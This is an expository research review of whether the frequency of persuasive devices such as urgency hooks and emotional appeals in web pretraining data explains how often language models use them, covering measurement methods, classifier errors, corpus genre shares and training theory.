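# How the prevalence of rhetorical devices in pretraining data shapes the default style of language models

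## The question and the background it needs

A large language model writes by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, most of it from the public web, and then train it further until it behaves as an assistant. Some of the web is written to sell things or win people over, and its writers rely on rhetorical devices, which are recognisable ways of wording or arranging a message to move or persuade the reader. An assistant can produce the same devices even when a user's request calls for none of them. The question is whether the frequency of a device in the training text explains how common it is in the model's default style, meaning the way the model writes when the prompt asks for no particular style.

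Suppose a shopper asks whether a $60 kettle with temperature control is worth buying over a $25 basic one. A plain answer might be, "Yes, if you make green tea or pour-over coffee, which taste better with water below boiling. For black tea and instant soup, the basic kettle works just as well at less than half the price." A rhetorical answer might be, "Picture your mother's face when you hand her a truly perfect cup (*emotional appeal*). The basic kettle gives you one temperature, and this one gives you six (*selective comparison*). Deals like this vanish fast, so order tonight (*urgency hook*)." The temperature comparison is accurate, but it leaves out the price, which the shopper mentioned and which favors the basic kettle.

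### The three devices and their honest uses

An emotional appeal is wording that seeks agreement by arousing a feeling such as fear, pride or pity. The feeling may fit the facts. A carbon monoxide alarm's manual should frighten people a little, and an accurate account of a famine will arouse pity even when written drily. But in the kettle answer the feeling replaces a reason, since the shopper learns nothing about kettles from the mother's face.

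An urgency hook presses the reader to act or read on now, for example by citing a deadline or claiming scarcity. A helpful answer mentions real reasons for urgency, such as a sale that ends at midnight, a tax deadline or a product recall. The kettle answer has no such reason, because a model without access to the shop's current prices has no basis for saying that the deal is about to end.

A selective comparison shows only the rivals, measures or facts that favour one side. Every comparison omits something, so omission alone is a poor test of fairness. A fair comparison shows how every option does on the measures that matter to the reader's decision, including those on which the favoured option loses. Lawyers can be selective in a closing speech because the jury knows which side they represent, but someone who asks an assistant for advice has no such warning.

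A count of devices therefore includes uses that are not faults, which is one of several reasons counting is difficult. Whether a use is a fault depends largely on genre (some researchers say "register"), a kind of text with its own purpose and habits, such as a product page or an encyclopedia entry. Boggia (2026) makes this argument in *Artificial Epanorthosis* about a related device, the dramatic self-correction, such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Such a line may suit a keynote speech but grate in a hospital discharge summary. Boggia concludes that developers should aim for the human rate in each genre and leave legitimate uses alone. "Rate" here means how often a device occurs per fixed amount of text, or the share of texts that contain it.

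### From web page to finished answer

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists five steps in order: data acquisition, pretraining, finetuning, preference tuning and inference (using the finished model). A rhetorical device reaches a reader only if it remains after each step.

Developers start collecting data with a web crawl, an automated copy of public pages. The best-known source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of pages. Developers add computer code, books, academic papers and Wikipedia (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). These additions are small compared with the crawl. For example, Common Crawl supplies 85.3% of the text in Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens.

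Developers then filter the crawl by deleting duplicates and discarding pages that fail quality checks, and they decide how much of each kind of text to keep. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute drew a mix of about six trillion tokens from a pool of about nine trillion cleaned tokens, repeating some text because it scored well on quality. A rhetorical device can therefore be common on the web but rare in the mix, or the reverse, so showing that training data caused a habit requires knowing the device's rate in the mix.

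Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model starts with random parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model is called a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

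Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Preference tuning follows, using judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically use these judgements to train a scoring model, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model is rewarded when, for example, its answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. Such a reward does not depend directly on prose style, but training on it can still change the model's style.

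The prompt comes last. It contains the user's question and may also include the earlier conversation and a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from whoever runs the service. The model then draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get a plain answer one time and a sales pitch the next. Because one answer is weak evidence of a default style, researchers need to measure how often a stylistic feature appears across many answers.

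### What a base model does with a piece of text

A base model continues whatever text it receives. *llms roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a product review that opens "I've been using this moisturizer for about six weeks now" and breaks off after "the difference is night and". The likely next word is "day", presumably followed by more praise in the same voice.

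The shopper's question about kettles has no such obvious continuation. A base model may treat it as the title of a forum thread and write replies, treat it as a heading on a shop's help page and write sales copy, or just add more questions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) recommends that anyone who wants an essay from a base model type the opening of one, "This is a 1000 word essay on...", instead of a request. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional way to make a base model act as an assistant, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, so that the most probable continuation is a helpful reply.

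This makes the default style of a base model hard to measure. Researchers must give the model some opening, even if only the marker that begins a document, and nearly every opening suggests a genre. A base model that continues a moisturizer review with gushing praise is doing what it was trained to do, and its praise is little evidence of how it would continue a chemistry lecture.

A stylistic habit in a recent base model doesn't necessarily come from the web. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, followed the main pretraining run with a shorter stage, called midtraining, in which they added examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Their base model had therefore already been trained on some assistant-like text.

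### Three accounts of default style

The simplest account, here called the frequency account, is that a model reproduces the frequencies of patterns in its training corpus. In Barolo's words, "overrepresented patterns in training data become overrepresented in outputs", and rare patterns stay rare. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim about repeated grammatical patterns. They found most of these patterns in the model's pretraining data and argue that later training does not overwrite them. However, finding a pattern in the corpus does not show that the model uses it at the same rate. Boggia extends the idea to persuasion, citing the copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages on the web, but calls this a plausible pressure that nobody has yet measured.

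Others hold that post-training installs the style. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of one model from successive stages of training and concluded that post-training "installs a fixed writing regime" on its fiction. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) studied words such as "delve" and "intricate" and suggests how this could happen. It proposes that the people who judge answers have a slight, hard-to-notice preference for certain words, which preference tuning turns into a conspicuous habit over a great many judgements. The same might happen with warm or emphatic sentences. Boggia makes this argument for dramatic self-correction, but acknowledges that it extrapolates from single words to whole devices.

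In the selection account, pretraining supplies many styles, and post-training selects one and amplifies it. The account comes from the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" in *LIMA*, for which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 example answers. They inferred that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas. Each post-training example is then evidence about which persona the assistant is, and raises the probability of those that would have given that answer. The word "amplifies" comes from *Echo Chamber*, for which Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mixtures of mathematics data. Under reinforcement learning,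 the models converged on the answer format of a single dataset in the mixture, which was not always the format that the base model had produced most often.

The hypothesis behind the selection account remains in dispute. Its supporters can cite both behavioural evidence and comparisons of models' internals, but *Represented but misread* (2026) also notes that gains from post-training keep growing as developers add fine-tuning data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a little post-training is enough. A criticism in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) is a bigger problem for questions of style. The hypothesis never defines its key terms, including "subdistribution of formats", so it is unclear whether a tendency to use false deadlines counts as a format.

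A little arithmetic helps to separate the accounts. Let *w* be the share of a model's answers that follow the habits of a given genre, and *r* the rate of a device within that genre. The overall rate *R* is then a weighted sum over genres:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

In a hypothetical example, urgency hooks appear in 40% of product pages and 1% of encyclopedia entries, and a model answers shopping questions like a product page one time in five and like an encyclopedia otherwise. Urgency hooks then appear in 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 1%, or 8.8%, of its answers. Post-training can change this rate without any change to the corpus. The rate drops to 1% if all the weight moves to the encyclopedia style and rises to 20.5% if the two styles get equal weight.

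On the frequency account, the corpus sets both the share of each genre and the rates of rhetorical devices within it, and post-training changes neither much. On the selection account, post-training mainly changes the shares. On the installation account, it changes the rates themselves or adds a genre, the assistant's reply, whose rates depend little on web text. Selection and installation can overlap. Zhao and colleagues also saw answers become more uniform within the format that became dominant, which looks like a change in rates as well as shares.

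Each account leads to different expectations about how often a device should appear:

| Account | Base model | Its post-trained version | Model pretrained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Close to the corpus rate for the genre of the prompt | Close to the base model's rate | Lower roughly in step with the filtering, before and after post-training |
| Installation | No marked excess over comparable human text | A clear rise or fall at some stage of post-training | Little different after post-training, because the same examples and judgements bring the habit back |
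| Selection | Widely variable, depending on the genre the prompt suggests | Close to the rate of one favoured style, which may be far from the corpus average | Dependent on whether the filter reached the style that post-training favours |

We cannot distinguish between frequency and selection by studying base models alone, since on both accounts a base model should follow the habits of whatever genre it is continuing. A large jump between a base model and its assistant counts against the frequency account, but it fits installation and selection about equally well. Li and colleagues found that post-training moved the model's style closer to ordinary amateur fiction and further from literary fiction. Even that result is open to both readings, since on the selection account the model could have settled on a style it already knew.

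Filtering the pretraining data while keeping post-training the same offers the sharpest contrast. Under the selection account, such a change in the data could have abrupt effects. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) states that identical post-training can produce different outcomes depending on what pretraining has made available. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, doubling the amount of one dataset in the pretraining mix changed which format became dominant, although the two base models had produced the formats in similar proportions. But such experiments require training a model from scratch, which Juzek and Ward (2024) observe in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* is beyond the means of most researchers. They also caution that explanations of overuse are not mutually exclusive and that several probably contribute. For example, a model could learn a device from web text, while the people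 who judged its answers influenced how often it uses that device.

### Suppression and removal

A rhetorical device that disappears from a model's ordinary answers may have been suppressed or removed. A suppressed device is rare in ordinary output, but a different prompt or a little further training readily brings it back. Neither change brings back a removed device, because the model no longer has the tendency to use it. Distinguishing suppression from removal therefore requires tests beyond counting devices in ordinary answers.

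SFT and RLHF change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out, so suppressing a behaviour does not leave an untouched, neutral model underneath. But changing those parameters does not guarantee that the behaviour is removed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites safety research in which behaviours from pretraining were harder to remove by post-training than the reverse. If rhetorical habits resemble those behaviours, which is an assumption, post-training is more likely to suppress a device learned from the web than to remove it.

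## Counting rhetorical devices, and how common they are in web text

To find out whether a device's frequency in the training text explains how often a model uses it, researchers need to measure its rate in both the corpus and the model's answers. Trillions of tokens are too many for people to read, so software does most of the counting. Its errors can easily be larger than the difference researchers are trying to detect between the two rates.

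### Labelled examples and the classifiers trained on them

Most automatic counting starts from examples that people have labelled by hand, and the best-developed labels come from the study of propaganda. According to *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025), Alfred and Elizabeth Lee described seven propaganda techniques in a 1939 book on the speeches of Father Coughlin, and in 2019 another group listed eighteen that are common in news articles. That group also built the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, in which annotators labelled every phrase that used one of the eighteen by technique.

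The annotators often disagreed. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites initial agreement scores of 0.30 to 0.34 on which phrases to mark, and 0.24 to 0.28 on the phrase and the technique together. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would give. After a third annotator helped settle the differences, the scores rose to 0.42–0.76 and 0.39–0.74. A classifier trained on such labels inherits the uncertainty, because many phrases have no agreed right answer. The corpus is also almost entirely propaganda, with 357 propaganda articles and 13 others. A classifier that has learned to detect appeals to fear from articles about terrorism may well miss them in an advertisement for water filters.

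Jose and colleagues used this corpus to train detectors for six techniques: name-calling, loaded language, doubt, appeal to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. These six account for 75% of the labelled phrases, and some rarer techniques have as few as 15 examples. For each of the six, they fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa-large, a language model often used for classification, to decide whether a sentence contained that technique.

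Three numbers describe how well such a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really contain the device, recall is the share of sentences with the device that the detector flags, and F1 is an average of the two that is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The six classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.82, with precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.81. When Jose and colleagues had earlier tried to find the exact phrases, F1 was only 0.30. Much of the improvement is presumably because the task is easier, since a sentence classifier does not have to locate where the phrase begins and ends.

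They then had three people annotate 200 articles written by the model Llama 3.1 and compared the counts per article using a score called kappa (again, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). For loaded language (words with strong emotional implications), the detector agreed with the annotators at 0.70 to 0.75, about as well as they agreed with one another. For appeals to fear, the annotators agreed with one another at 0.77 to 0.78, but the detector agreed with them at only 0.45 to 0.52. For "doubt", the detector's scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, so Jose and colleagues dropped it from their analysis.

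The classifiers wrongly flagged "Raw sugar prices are languishing at multi-year lows" as loaded language and a news report's question about the next big earthquake as an appeal to fear. They responded to strong words in both sentences, although neither is manipulative. They therefore cannot tell a fair warning, such as one in a carbon monoxide alarm's manual, from a scare tactic.

Prompting a general-purpose language model to find the techniques takes less work than training a classifier, but none of the models tested in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* beat a fine-tuned system based on RoBERTa. They outperformed an older baseline at detecting name-calling, but not at detecting loaded language, doubt or exaggeration. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is worth repeating with current ones, although better models would not make the human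 labels more consistent.

Of the emotional appeals, the six techniques cover fear, group pride and emotive wording in general, but have no category for pity or guilt. They also have none for urgency hooks or selective comparisons. Urgency hooks should be easier to add, because they rely on stock phrases such as "ends tonight" and "while stocks last". Selective comparisons are much harder, because the fault lies in what the writer left out. A classifier would need the prices to detect anything wrong with the kettle comparison.

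### Pattern detectors and the human rate

Researchers can search for a fixed pattern of words instead of training a classifier. For example, a search for "only", a number and "left in stock" would find many scarcity messages. Such searches take little compute and are easy to repeat, but most patterns also match text that doesn't use the rhetorical device.

Boggia measured how much this matters for dramatic self-correction, using a detector that looks for the Italian equivalent of "not X but Y". Two annotators labelled 206 passages of about 150 words each, 180 written by people and 26 by models. They gave the same label to 66% of the candidates, with a kappa of 0.35, and then settled each disagreement. Against the settled labels, the detector had a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.52.

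That average combines a precision of 0.82 on model text with 0.17 on human text. The published totals imply that 18 of about 22 flags on model text were correct, but only 5 of about 29 on human text. Models use the construction for effect, whereas people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrasts, such as "not on Monday but on Tuesday".

Suppose the detector flags 100 passages in a million words of model text and 100 in a million words of human text. About 82 of the flags on model text are genuine, against 17 on human text, so the models use the device nearly five times as often despite the equal counts. This assumes that the detector misses the same proportion of cases in both, which may not be true. In transcribed speech, the detector found only one self-correction in seven, mainly because Italian speakers tend to introduce them with words like *cioè* ("that is"), which it does not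 look for.

Even a perfect count needs something to compare it with. Boggia proposes an index that divides the model's rate by the human rate in the same genre:

EI = D / H

*D* is the number of uses per 10,000 words of model text, and *H* is the same figure for human text. EI is the "Epanorthosis Index", named after the classical term for self-correction. An index of 1 means the model uses the device as often as human writers do, and an index of 2 means it uses it twice as often. The same ratio would work for urgency hooks or appeals to fear.

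Detector errors can distort the index. In Boggia's small English study, for example, models scored 33.5 in oratory and human speakers 14.9, for an index of 2.2. Boggia did not validate the English detector separately. If it were as precise as the Italian detector on model and human text, the true rates would be about 27 and 2.5, and the index would be almost 11. With the same precision, a measured index of 1 would mean a true index of nearly 5.

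Suitable human text is also hard to find. Boggia's human speeches include addresses by Lincoln and Jefferson, so part of the gap in oratory may come from changes in public speaking since the nineteenth century. Boggia had no openly licensed human sample of promotional writing, the genre most often suspected of teaching models these habits, and so could not calculate an index for it.

### Correcting a count for the classifier's errors

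Researchers can correct a classifier's total count without knowing which of its decisions were wrong if they know its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the chance that the classifier flags a sentence that contains the device. Specificity is the chance that it does not flag a sentence that lacks the device.

Let *p* be the true share of sentences with the device and *q* the share that the classifier flags. The flagged sentences are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

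q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of the sentences in a corpus, the true share is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.81 − 0.05), or about 3.9%, less than half the raw figure. The sensitivity is the average recall of the detector built by Jose and colleagues. They do not report its specificity, so the 0.95 is assumed for illustration, as is the 8%.

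In a corpus of 10,000 sentences, about 395 would contain the device, and the classifier would find 320 of them. It would also wrongly flag 480 of the other 9,605. Its precision would therefore be 40%, although the classifier scored 82% in testing. The two figures can differ because precision depends on how common the device is. When nearly every sentence is plain, even a small error rate on plain sentences can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

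Test sets often hide this problem because researchers make them more balanced than real text. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) used labelled tweets and news in which items without any persuasion technique far outnumbered the rest, so the researchers discarded many of those items to even out the two groups. Jose and colleagues also removed items from the larger class when training their classifiers. This is sensible for training, but precision measured on balanced data will be higher than it would be on a web corpus.

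The correction is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. With 8% of sentences flagged and a sensitivity of 0.81, the result changes as follows:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share of sentences |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.8% |
| 0.97 | 6.4% |
| 0.95 | 3.9% |
| 0.93 | 1.4% |
| 0.92 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.92, false positives alone would explain every flag. At 0.99, the classifier misses more true cases than it flags wrongly, so the true share is higher than the raw share. Below 0.92, the formula gives a negative share, a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the corpus.

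Researchers would need to check roughly 1,800 plain sentences by hand to estimate a specificity of about 0.95 to within one percentage point. They would need to repeat this for each genre and for model text, since Boggia's results show how much a detector's errors can differ between sources.

Uncorrected counts also make different texts look more alike than they are. If the classifier in the example flagged 8% of sentences in one corpus and 16% in another, the corrected shares would be 3.9% and 14.5%, a ratio of nearly four to one instead of two to one. A study that compared raw counts across corpora could understate how closely models follow their training data.

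False positives are a bigger problem when classifying whole documents than when classifying sentences. If errors are independent, a classifier with a specificity of 0.95 has an 87% chance of wrongly flagging at least one sentence on a 40-sentence page that never uses the device. Estimating the share of web pages that contain an emotional appeal therefore requires a much stricter classifier than estimating the share of sentences that do. Jose and colleagues reduced false positives by accepting a flag only when the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.90, but a stricter threshold also misses more real cases.

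### How much of the web is trying to sell something

Measurements of genre are more common than counts of rhetorical devices, because linguists have long sorted web pages by purpose. One useful category is promotion, which *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification of Documents* (2022) defines as "a subjective text intended to sell or promote an event, product, or service". The share of promotional pages is only a rough guide to how common the devices are, because a product page may only list dimensions and materials, and a charity's annual report may be full of appeals to pity.

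*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful figures for English. They come from HPLT v2, a large collection drawn from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, in which a classifier labelled documents by genre. Advertisements and commercial sites made up about 421 billion tokens, or roughly 15% of the some 2,849 billion in the nine main genres. This share is approximate because documents with two labels count twice and the total leaves out documents with none. Opinionated texts, which include reviews and sermons, add another 416 billion tokens, bringing the two genres to about 29% of the labelled text. Informational pages are the largest genre, at 695 billion tokens.

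The share of promotional text varies widely between languages. In *CLASSLA-web* (2024), a set of seven South Slavic web corpora, promotion made up 23% of the Slovenian texts but only 5–8% of the Bosnian, Montenegrin and Macedonian ones, where news dominated. The share rose with the country's GDP per head (a correlation of 0.94), presumably because richer countries have more online commerce. In newer crawls of the same languages, described in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), promotion made up 12–20% of the Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian texts and less of the others. If models simply reproduce their corpora, a model trained mostly on Slovenian should sound more promotional than one trained mostly on Macedonian. Nobody appears to have tested this, though it would be a fairly clean natural experiment.

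How developers choose pages also affects which kinds of persuasive writing a corpus contains. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) compared a general crawl of the .uk domain with a collection of pages that at least three Reddit users had upvoted. The crawl contained considerably more promotional text, including many shopping pages. The Reddit collection contained more argument, including opinion columns and political blogs. People upvote articles that make them angry more often than they upvote advertisements, so selecting pages by popularity may replace promotion with argument.

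Persuasive writing is also spread across several genre labels. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into 24 formats. "Product Page" and "Spam / Ads" are the obvious categories for sales writing, but an organisation's "About" page may also contain self-promotion, and press releases, "top 10" lists and user reviews each have their own format. The "Product Page" category also includes university course descriptions. A researcher who counted only the two obvious categories would miss much of the web's sales writing and include some text that does little selling.

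### What filtering does to the mix

Most developers filter the raw crawl before training, which changes these proportions. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) randomly sampled texts from seven open corpora and had GPT-4o-mini assign each text to one of 13 themes. Three of the corpora (C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb) rely on simple rules and deduplication. For the other four, developers also used a machine-learned filter, such as one that scores how closely a page resembles Wikipedia or how educational it is. These four contained significantly less advertising.

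Machine-learned filters score pages on qualities such as educational value rather than on persuasion, and advertising tends to score badly. But an advertisement that is fluent and informative can still score well on a single measure of quality. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, examined samples from the quality tiers of the Nemotron-CC corpus and found documents that had heavy commercial bias or that were purely marketing, even in the "high" tier.

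The filters can also increase the share of other persuasive subjects. Wettig and colleagues measured how two popular filters change the topics in a corpus. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which selects for educational value, cut the share of finance and business from 7.5% to 3.7% but raised religion from 4.8% to 8.1%. The filter for the DCLM corpus cut finance and business only to 5.9% and raised politics from 7.9% to 12.4%. A page about politics may be a neutral report, so these shifts do not prove that emotional appeals became more common. But they show that a drop in advertising does not imply a drop in all three devices. Urgency hooks probably decline along with shopping pages, while appeals to fear and pride might hold steady or rise.

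Developers have some reason to keep filtering out commercial text, since the small model that Myntti and colleagues trained only on such text was among their worst performers on standard benchmarks. But those benchmarks do not measure style, so if developers use them to choose data, any reduction in rhetorical devices will be accidental.

### Urgency and scarcity on shopping sites

One large study counted urgency directly, although not in a training corpus. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) searched about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites for "dark patterns", design choices that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. The researchers built a crawler that visited product pages, added items to the cart and headed for the checkout, as a shopper would. They split the pages into some 13 million pieces of text, grouped similar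 pieces by computer and inspected the groups by hand.

Urgency messages appeared on 437 sites, or 3.9% of the total, and scarcity messages on 609, or 5.4%. The urgency messages were 393 countdown timers and 88 claims that an offer would end soon, with no deadline given. Most of the scarcity messages, 632 of them, were low-stock notices. The crawl also found 169 cases of "confirmshaming", an emotional appeal that makes refusal embarrassing, as in a button that reads "No thanks, I like paying full price".

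Some of these messages were provably false. Mathur and colleagues revisited the sites every four hours for five days and found that 157 of the 393 timers were deceptive, because the timer restarted or the offer stayed available after it ran out. They could prove deception in only 17 low-stock notices, some of which came from software that lowered the stated stock on a fixed schedule. Many of the other messages may have been honest.

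The percentages are a lower bound because the researchers looked only at text, on at most five product pages per site, and did not examine home pages or marketing emails. Their category of limited-time messages also covers only claims that conceal the deadline, so a plain "sale ends Sunday" would not count. More popular sites were more likely to use dark patterns, so the share of sites understates how often shoppers encounter them.

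These messages may, however, be less common in pretraining data than on the pages shoppers see. Mathur and colleagues had to wait for pop-ups to appear and use special software to catch text that changed while the page was open, such as a countdown. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, without running the scripts that produce many timers and pop-ups. It also doesn't add items to a shopping cart, so it rarely captures warnings that a cart is about to expire.

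Processing may then remove urgency messages that reach the crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, was made from Common Crawl. The steps include extracting the main text of each page, applying several sets of quality rules and removing near-duplicate pages. Extraction tools are designed to discard menus, banners and buttons, where notices like "Only 3 left" often appear. Some pipelines also delete lines that lack closing punctuation, which would remove many of the same notices. Nobody has measured how many urgency messages are lost this way, so the loss is an inference from how the tools work.

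The urgency that reaches a model probably comes more from ordinary sentences in blog posts, event notices and sales copy than from countdown timers, so if models learn urgency from their corpora, they should learn it as prose. In one of the C4 samples that Mansour and Heckel print, an announcement for a barbecue class urges readers to "put this on your calendar now". A sample from RefinedWeb advertises pumpkin candles with an "irresistible" aroma.

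### The missing count

A search of the preprint literature found no count of emotional appeals, urgency hooks or selective comparisons in a pretraining corpus. Boggia noted the same gap for self-correction.

The closest substitute is the dataset that Idahl and colleagues released. They trained a small model to label documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias, and applied it to more than three billion documents. The "heavy" level of commercial bias, one of five, covers marketing language and persuasive techniques. The commercial bias label is therefore closer to rhetoric than a genre label is, but it lumps all commercial devices together and does not cover political or religious persuasion. Most of the labelled documents are in European languages other than English. Idahl and colleagues checked the labels against those of Gemini 3 Pro rather than human judgement, so both models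 could be making the same mistakes.

Their work suggests that computing power is not the main obstacle. One run labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours on 3,936 graphics processors. A count of rhetorical devices would not need to cover a whole corpus, because a random sample of a few million sentences would give precise shares for each large genre. Reliable labels would be much harder to get. Researchers would have to get annotators to agree on what counts, measure the classifier's errors in every genre, and weight the genres by their share of the final training mix, including any text the developer repeats. For selective comparisons, annotators would often need to look up facts that the page leaves out.

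Until someone does this, researchers have only proxies for how common rhetorical devices are in the corpus. These proxies show that commercial writing is a substantial minority of English web text, and that its share of a model's training data depends heavily on language and filtering. They don't measure how often commercial pages use a particular device, so urgency hooks could appear in 2% of those pages or 40%. Researchers can use the proxies to predict which way a change of corpus would shift a model's style, but not how often the model would use a given device.

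### Model-written text in the training mix

Recent web crawls also contain text written by language models, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. If an urgency hook is common both in a recent crawl and in a model's answers, the model may have learned it from the web, or it may have spread to the web from earlier models.

The best figures on how much text people produce with language models come from academic writing. Boggia cites an analysis by Kobak and colleagues, who inferred from shifts in vocabulary that people had used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and on about 40% in some subfields. Boggia also cites Liang and colleagues, who estimated that models had substantially modified 6% to 17% of the text in peer reviews for major AI conferences. Neither figure can be extended to the web as a whole. The share of sales copy produced with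 models could be higher, since businesses need a lot of it and it is quick to generate, but that is a guess.

Machine translation is an older source of machine-written text, and it accounts for 306 billion tokens, or about 11% of the labelled total, in the English collection that Myntti and colleagues used. A translated advertisement probably keeps its deadline and its appeal to pride, but perhaps in wording that a detector built for native English would miss.

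Developers also add synthetic data on purpose. Idahl and colleagues mention BeyondWeb, a project that rephrased existing documents and reported training 7.7 times faster as a result, and their own release covers some 78 million documents from SYNTH, a collection of synthetic instructions and conversations. Rephrasing could remove a rhetorical device, preserve it or introduce a new one, depending on the model and its instructions. Mansour and Heckel's results suggest that rephrased text keeps some traces of its source. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite texts from C4 and FineWeb, then trained a classifier to tell which corpus each text came from. The classifier was right 87% of the time on the originals and 80% on freely reworded versions. Accuracy fell to 66% when the instructions also discouraged paragraphs and lists. The surviving traces were largely matters of formatting and content, so the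 experiment doesn't show whether rhetorical devices such as appeals to fear survive rephrasing.

Filtering can bring a model's style into a corpus even when developers add no synthetic text. The DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a reference set, which, according to Wettig and colleagues, consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. It therefore selects the pages that read most like an assistant's answers, even if people wrote all of them. If GPT-4 often used warm encouragement or emphatic contrast, such a filter could make these devices more common in the corpus, and a base model trained on it would seem to have learned them from the web.

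Crawl dates could partly solve this problem. FineWeb draws on crawls from 2013 to 2024 and records when each page was collected, so researchers could use the same extraction and filters to measure a device in pages from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The earlier pages would provide a baseline of promotional writing almost entirely by humans, which Boggia's study lacked. A higher rate in the later pages would show how much more common the device has become on the web, although changing fashions in marketing could explain some of the increase.

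## How a base model picks up the frequencies in its data

The way developers train a base model gives a strong reason to expect its output to follow the frequencies in its corpus, and also explains why those frequencies depend on the preceding text.

### Why matching the data gives the lowest loss

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to reduce an error score called the cross-entropy loss. For each token of real text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss rises as this probability falls, and becomes very large as the probability nears zero.

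Suppose the words "Sale ends" appear many times in a corpus, followed by "tonight" in 30% of cases and "Sunday" in the other 70%. If the model gives "tonight" a probability of *q*, its average loss at that point is:

L(q) = −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.611, when *q* is 0.3. It rises to 0.693 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.765 when *q* is 0.1. A model that gave "Sunday" a probability of 1 would usually be right, but its loss would be infinite as soon as "tonight" appeared. Training therefore pushes the model towards the 30/70 split in the data rather than towards always choosing the more common word.

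The same holds for any number of possible tokens. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that the cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. The constant depends only on the data, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. They must be equal in each context separately, so the right probability for "tonight" may differ between a shop's page and a news report.

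A rhetorical device is harder to analyse than a single token because it can be worded in many ways. If a model's next-token probabilities were all exactly right, the rate of every device would be right too, since the probability of a passage is the product of its next-token probabilities. But a real model's probabilities are approximate, and many small errors could add up to a large error in how often a device appears.

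*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect otherwise. The argument sorts possible continuations into classes, which could be texts with an urgency hook and texts without one. If a model wrote hooks in 60% of cases where the data had them in 40%, it could reduce its loss by making every continuation with a hook a little less likely. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can estimate in advance how likely its own continuation is to contain a hook. The paper proves that no improvements of this kind remain exactly when the model's class probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match the frequencies in the data. It has only partial proofs that pretraining gets a model to that point.

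They tested the idea on mathematics and trivia questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. When a base model gave its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer was correct for about 70% of such questions. Calibration on mathematics was worse when the models reasoned step by step first, as the theory predicts, because a model can't anticipate an answer it hasn't worked out yet.

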